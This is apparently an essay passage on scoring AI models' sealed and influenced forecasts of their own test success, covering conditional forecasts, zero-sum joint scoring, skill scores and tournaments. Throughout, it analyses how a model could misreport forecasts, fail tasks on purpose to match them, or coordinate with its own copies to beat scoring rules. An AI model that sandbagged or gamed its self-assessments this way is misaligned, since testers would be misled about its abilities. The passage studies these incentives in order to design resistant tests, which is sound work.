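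If 5% of forecasts go unread and only those are scored, the tester needs about 2,000 tasks to score 100 forecasts. The tester must also run the tasks with unread forecasts under the default conditions, even when a low forecast would have led to extra help. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the unread cases occur only in the world model that the system uses for planning. This variant requires the designers to be able to specify that model.

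Armstrong and O'Rourke warn testers who draw an unread case not to ask another copy of the model the same question, because the first copy may predict what will happen after people read the second copy's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem with two companies whose systems both predict semiconductor prices. Each system predicts as if nobody will read its own prediction but people will read the other's. The predictions can then settle on a fixed point, which the design was meant to avoid. A tester who averages forecasts from five copies should therefore hide all five at once.

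Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the system to a short list of safe answers, and people always read the one it gives. This works well for questions where reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. With the earlier response function, 0.64 + 0.2p, the success rate is between 64% and 84% whatever the forecast. The answer "more likely to succeed than fail" is therefore correct, although an exact forecast would affect the result.

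### A separate forecast for each response

If a tester wants to act on every forecast, the model can give a separate forecast for each action the tester might take. Under the threshold rule, it would forecast 70% with the tools and 30% without. Both can be correct, even though any single forecast would be wrong under this rule. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* compares this to climate projections, which give a future temperature for each level of emissions because governments may change their policies in response. The model doesn't have to predict how the tester will react, which it would have to do if asked for the whole of f.

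This works if the forecast can affect the result only through the listed actions. If the model reads its forecast while it works, its chance of success with the tools may depend on the forecast, so a fresh instance that hasn't seen the forecast should take the test.

Forecasts are harder to score when they affect how the model is tested. In an example adapted from Boeken and colleagues, a model solves a task 50% of the time with a debugger and 25% of the time with a search engine, and the tester always provides the tool with the higher forecast. If the model forecasts both rates honestly, it gets the debugger and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If it forecasts 20% for the debugger but stays honest about the search engine, it gets the search engine and has an expected loss of 0.19. The tester never sees that the debugger forecast was wrong, because the model never uses the debugger.

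In that case, the forecast for the tool in use is still accurate. But Boeken and colleagues also give a rule for choosing actions that makes even that forecast inaccurate. In the two-tool example, honest forecasts lead the system to use the debugger, while forecasting 40% for both tools leads it to use the search engine. The expected loss with the search engine is then 0.21, still lower than the 0.25 for honest forecasts.

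Their impossibility theorem extends this beyond Brier loss to any scoring rule under which a somewhat inaccurate forecast of an easy outcome can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. For every such rule, some way of choosing actions rewards an inaccurate forecast of the action taken. However, several remedies are possible because a tester can control how actions are chosen or use more information to compute the score.

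#### Rewarding the result

If the tester always takes the action with the best forecast, the model's reward can include the tester's benefit from the result. Suppose the model receives 1 point for a success, plus 0.2 times the quadratic score (1 minus the Brier loss). With honest forecasts, the tester chooses the debugger, and the model's expected reward is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If the model misreports so that the tester chooses the search engine, its expected reward is about 0.41.

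Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the weight on the forecast score is smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions. Here the difference is 0.25, so no improvement in the forecast score can make up for choosing the worse tool. The tester needs to know a lower limit for that difference in advance. The reward also doesn't check the forecast for the unused tool, so the model would earn the same reward whether it forecast 25% or 5% for the search engine.

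#### Scoring only the inaccuracy

Manipulation pays because Brier loss penalises unpredictability as well as inaccuracy. The other remedy scores only the inaccuracy, (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true success rate. The tester doesn't know q, but can estimate it by running the task n times after the same forecast. If s is the share of successes, the penalty is

(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

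The subtraction corrects for chance variation in s, so the average penalty is exactly (p − q)² whenever n is at least 2, although a single penalty can be negative. If a model forecasts 90% and succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its penalty is 0.01 − 0.0084 = 0.0016.

This method also works for ordinary forecasts if a true forecast exists. With the response function 0.64 + 0.2p, a forecast of 90% had the best expected quadratic score. Under the new penalty, that forecast loses 0.0064 on average, while the honest forecast of 80% loses nothing. The method suits AI tests well because a tester can run a model on the same task 20 times, whereas a weather forecaster sees only one outcome for tomorrow.

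The new penalty also removes the incentive to fail on purpose. Under Brier loss, a system with an ability of 60% gains 0.24 points on average by forecasting 0 and then failing. Under the new penalty, the average loss is zero whether the system fails this way or forecasts honestly and tries to succeed, so even a small reward for correct answers makes trying the better choice. If the forecast also affects the system's ability, that reward still encourages some exaggeration. For example, if the highest success rate the system can reach is 0.64 + 0.2p, where p is its forecast, a reward of 0.1 points per correct answer raises the best forecast from 80% to about 82%.

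The attempts have to be independent. A system that could coordinate its runs might forecast 50% and solve exactly 10 of 20, which would give it an average penalty of −0.013. Using fresh instances without shared memory makes coordination harder.

#### Randomising the response

The tester can also choose actions at random and divide each forecast's loss by the probability of the action taken, a method that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* credits to Chen and colleagues (2011). Suppose the tester provides the tool with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other tool 10% of the time. The loss in the 10% case is multiplied by ten, which offsets its rarity, so the expected total is the sum of the ordinary losses for both tools. The model can't reduce that sum by changing which tool it is likely to get. Forecasting 20% for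 the debugger would add 0.09 to the sum.

This method checks the forecasts for both tools. But the tester must know the exact probabilities and be willing to use the worse tool sometimes. The large weights also make scores noisy.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) shows how competition can remove the incentive to manipulate. In one example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A single forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected Brier loss, but it leaves the patient without extra care.

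Asking for a separate forecast for each action doesn't solve this. If the hospital chooses the action with the lower forecast risk, honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected loss of 0.16. A forecaster can prevent the extra care by forecasting a 90% risk without it and a 95% risk with it, which reduces the expected loss to 0.09.

Hudson's solution has four steps:

1. Two forecasters with the same information each forecast the result of every possible action.
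2. For each action, the decision-maker considers only the more favourable forecast.
3. The decision-maker takes the action that then looks best.
4. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the other's.

If both forecasters lied about the extra care, either could gain by telling the truth. If one switched to an honest forecast of 20% while the other still said 95%, the hospital would provide the care, and the honest forecaster's expected loss would be 0.56 lower than its rival's. Making the outcome more predictable doesn't help either forecaster beat the other, because it improves both scores equally.

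Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action, and both forecasters give honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this for every possible set of preferences. Forecasts for the actions not taken can still be inaccurate.

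Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the action with the highest expected value. Hudson trained ordinary forecasters so that they could learn from their influence on the choice. They became very accurate about the actions chosen, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also levelled off early. Under zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving.

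Another experiment started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a forecaster reduced this behaviour faster than training that only stopped rewarding it. The experiments used small networks in an artificial setting, so they support the theorem more than they show how language models would behave.

The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them had no information and always forecast 50%, its Brier loss would be 0.25 whatever happened. Subtracting that constant from the other forecaster's loss would leave that forecaster with the ordinary incentive to manipulate.

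#### When one forecaster takes the test

Zero-sum scoring stops working if one forecaster also takes the test and can fail on purpose. Hudson's proof assumes that forecasters affect the outcome only through the decision-maker's choice, but a forecaster who takes the test can affect it directly.

Suppose the test-taker forecasts p, an outside forecaster forecasts r, and the true success rate is q. With Brier loss, the test-taker's expected advantage is

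(r − q)² − (p − q)².

The test-taker can make the second term zero by forecasting the success rate it plans to achieve. It then gains most by moving that rate as far as possible from the outsider's forecast. If its ability is 80% and the outsider forecasts 80%, it can forecast 0%, fail on purpose and gain 0.64 points. If the outsider expects this and forecasts 0%, the test-taker can gain the same amount by trying its best.

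In equilibrium, the outsider forecasts 40%, while the test-taker tries its best on a random half of the tasks and deliberately fails the rest. Its expected advantage is 0.16 on every task. The contest has made the test-taker's results harder for others to predict, which is the opposite of what a tester wants. An extra point for each correct answer would fix this, because trying would then earn 0.8 points on average against an outsider who forecasts 80%, while failing deliberately would earn 0.64.

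The formula is a useful measure of self-knowledge if the forecasts are sealed and something else ensures that the system makes a full effort. Its result is positive only when the system's forecasts are closer to its true success rates than the outsider's are.

### When a copy can guess the forecast

A fresh instance may infer a sealed forecast without seeing it. It has the same parameters as the forecaster and sees the same task, so it could guess what it would have forecast. If it guessed "about 30%", it could fail often enough to match. Planted forecasts would not reveal this, because the instance would be responding to its own guess, not to text in its context.

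This is an argument about what could happen. No published experiment seems to have shown a model adjusting its result to match a sealed forecast of its own performance. To do so, the model would have to guess the forecast, control its result and have a reason to make them match.

There is indirect evidence that models can give matching answers without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions previously given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some instructions said only to pick an answer, while others said to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. In the main comparison, seven open models matched each other more often than people did when told only to pick. When told to coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the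 Nottingham questions.

Models from the same family matched considerably more often because their answers varied less. That makes the problem more plausible for two copies of one model. But Aharon and colleagues found that models consistently failed at tasks requiring common sense about numbers, so they may also struggle to coordinate on a numerical forecast. More reasoning didn't help the GPT-oss models coordinate and sometimes made them worse at it.

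Overconfidence also makes matching harder, unless the plan is to forecast 0 and leave every answer blank. Unless correct answers earn enough reward, two copies might independently choose that plan, just as people asked to name the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100.

The forum post *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues more broadly that systems able to reason about each other's choices could cooperate without communicating, and that this would defeat the counterfactual oracle.

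To check whether copies of a model adjust their performance to match their forecasts, a tester could tell a random half of the copies that a sealed forecast exists and that its accuracy matters, and tell the others nothing about forecasts. If copies do adjust, the informed group should do worse, especially on tasks with low forecasts. As with planted forecasts, detecting a six-point difference would take more than 1,000 runs per group. The test would miss a model that assumed a forecast existed even when nobody mentioned one.

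### What should count

A sealed forecast should count towards a self-knowledge score if a fresh instance of the model took the test. The tester should score every task the model forecast, including those it skipped, because dropping skipped tasks would let the model avoid being scored on its worst errors. The published result should also include the score of an outside forecaster with the same information, to separate self-knowledge from an ability to recognise hard tasks.

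If the test-taker, the testers or their software saw the forecast, the result belongs in a separate table with an estimate of f, which the planted-forecast experiment described earlier can provide. With 1,090 runs at each of the two extreme forecasts, the tester might report a slope of 0.10, plus or minus 0.07. Under Brier loss, a score-maximising forecast can differ from the resulting success rate by at most half the slope. If f is close to a straight line, the incentive to maximise the score could therefore explain an error of at most about 8.5 points, which is half of the highest slope in that range.

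There is a good case for publishing influenced forecasts. Users will read a model's forecasts, and software may assign work according to them, so a sealed test leaves out part of what happens in use. Under the threshold rule, a model could score perfectly on sealed forecasts by saying 30%, yet succeed 70% of the time once people see the forecast and give it tools. Someone deciding how to use the model needs to know both figures.

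Forecasts that influence the result are poor evidence of self-knowledge, since a model that gives up after a pessimistic forecast can still be perfectly calibrated. The results also depend on how testers react to the forecasts, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same model. Using this score to choose between versions of a model could favour those that exaggerate. Combining sealed and influential forecasts in one average would hide these problems.

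If a system can control its result, forecast accuracy should not count on its own. The tester should also report the success rate, the reward for correct answers, and any evidence that the system tried its best. Sealing the forecast is not enough, since a system can follow the same plan in both the forecasting run and the test run.

### A scoreboard for two systems

Suppose two systems make sealed forecasts for 100 tasks each. System A solves 95% of its tasks and always forecasts 95%. System B solves 60%. It forecasts 90% for half of its tasks and 30% for the other half, and both forecasts match its success rates on those halves.

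A skill score compares each system's loss with that of a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (system's Brier loss / reference Brier loss).

The usual reference is the base rate, which here means forecasting the system's overall success rate for every task. A skill of zero means the system's forecasts were no better than this reference, and a negative skill means they were worse.

| | System A | System B |
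|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 60% |
| Brier loss | 0.0475 | 0.15 |
| Brier loss of the base rate | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0% | 37.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

System A has the lower Brier loss only because it rarely fails. Unlike System B's, its forecasts don't indicate which tasks it will fail. If a person checked the 50 tasks to which System B gave its lower forecasts, they would find 35 of its 40 failures on average. Checking 50 of System A's tasks would find only half of its 5 failures on average. But System A would still leave fewer failures undetected, 2.5 compared with System B's 5. System A is the better choice for a user who wants the work done, even though System B forecasts itself better.

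The skill score does not show where System B's information comes from. Suppose an outside forecaster predicts 80% for the half that System B finds easy and 40% for the other half. The outsider's loss is 0.16, so System B's skill against it is only about 6%. If the outsider matched System B's forecasts of 90% and 30%, that skill would be zero, and the results would provide no evidence of self-knowledge.

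Real models can have strongly negative skill. In the coding experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, the forecasts GPT made after attempting the tasks had a skill of about −75%. Nobody knows the base rate until the test is over, so a fairer reference is the success rate on an earlier set of similar tasks.

Like the other measures, skill can reward deliberate failure on hard tasks. If System B deliberately failed every task in its harder half and forecast 0 for each, its success rate would fall to 45%, but its skill would rise from 37.5% to 82%.

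With only 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on System B's loss is about ±0.04. System A's expected 5 failures are too few to show reliably whether it can anticipate them, so it needs to be tested on harder tasks.

### Benchmarks and tournaments

Current tests of self-forecasting meet some of these conditions. The forecasts in *Blind Spots* and *OWE-Bench* could not affect the results, so both provide evidence about self-knowledge, but readers need an outside forecaster to interpret that evidence. *rTaste* includes an outside forecaster, although its questions are not mainly about the agent's own skill. Barkan and colleagues' SWE-bench forecasts stayed in the model's conversation, so they belong in the separate table. None of these studies estimates f.

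*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that most real-world forecasting contests give prizes only to the highest-ranked entrants, which can encourage them to take large risks instead of reporting what they believe. Suppose two entrants both think an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the lower Brier loss wins. If both forecast 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize. If one forecasts 100% instead, that entrant has a 70% chance of winning. According to the paper, this misreporting also happens in practice, for example in an annual contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. AI developers competing for first place on a leaderboard would have a similar incentive.

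Rankings also discourage entrants from sharing information. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that rivals can use a published explanation to improve their own position. On some platforms they can also see each other's probabilities, and a forecast of 100% from someone with a good record may reveal private information even without an explanation. If an AI entrant published a self-forecast, rivals could copy it, and the entrant would lose its advantage from self-knowledge. The organiser should therefore keep all forecasts sealed until entries close.

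Questions about the entrants themselves need further safeguards. Rubi and Johannes mention prediction markets on whether a particular person would find a research or romantic partner. A high probability could make that person seem more desirable and so affect the outcome. An AI entrant forecasting its own test result has more direct control over the outcome, because it can fail on purpose.

Even with sealed forecasts, an entrant in a ranked tournament could gain by failing deliberately. If its rivals all expected it to do well, it could forecast a poor result, fail and overtake them. Leaving its own forecast out of the ranking would remove the gain to its own score, but failing would still lower its rivals' scores and improve its position. The organiser should therefore exclude questions about how entrants will perform from everyone's ranking and publish those forecasts separately.
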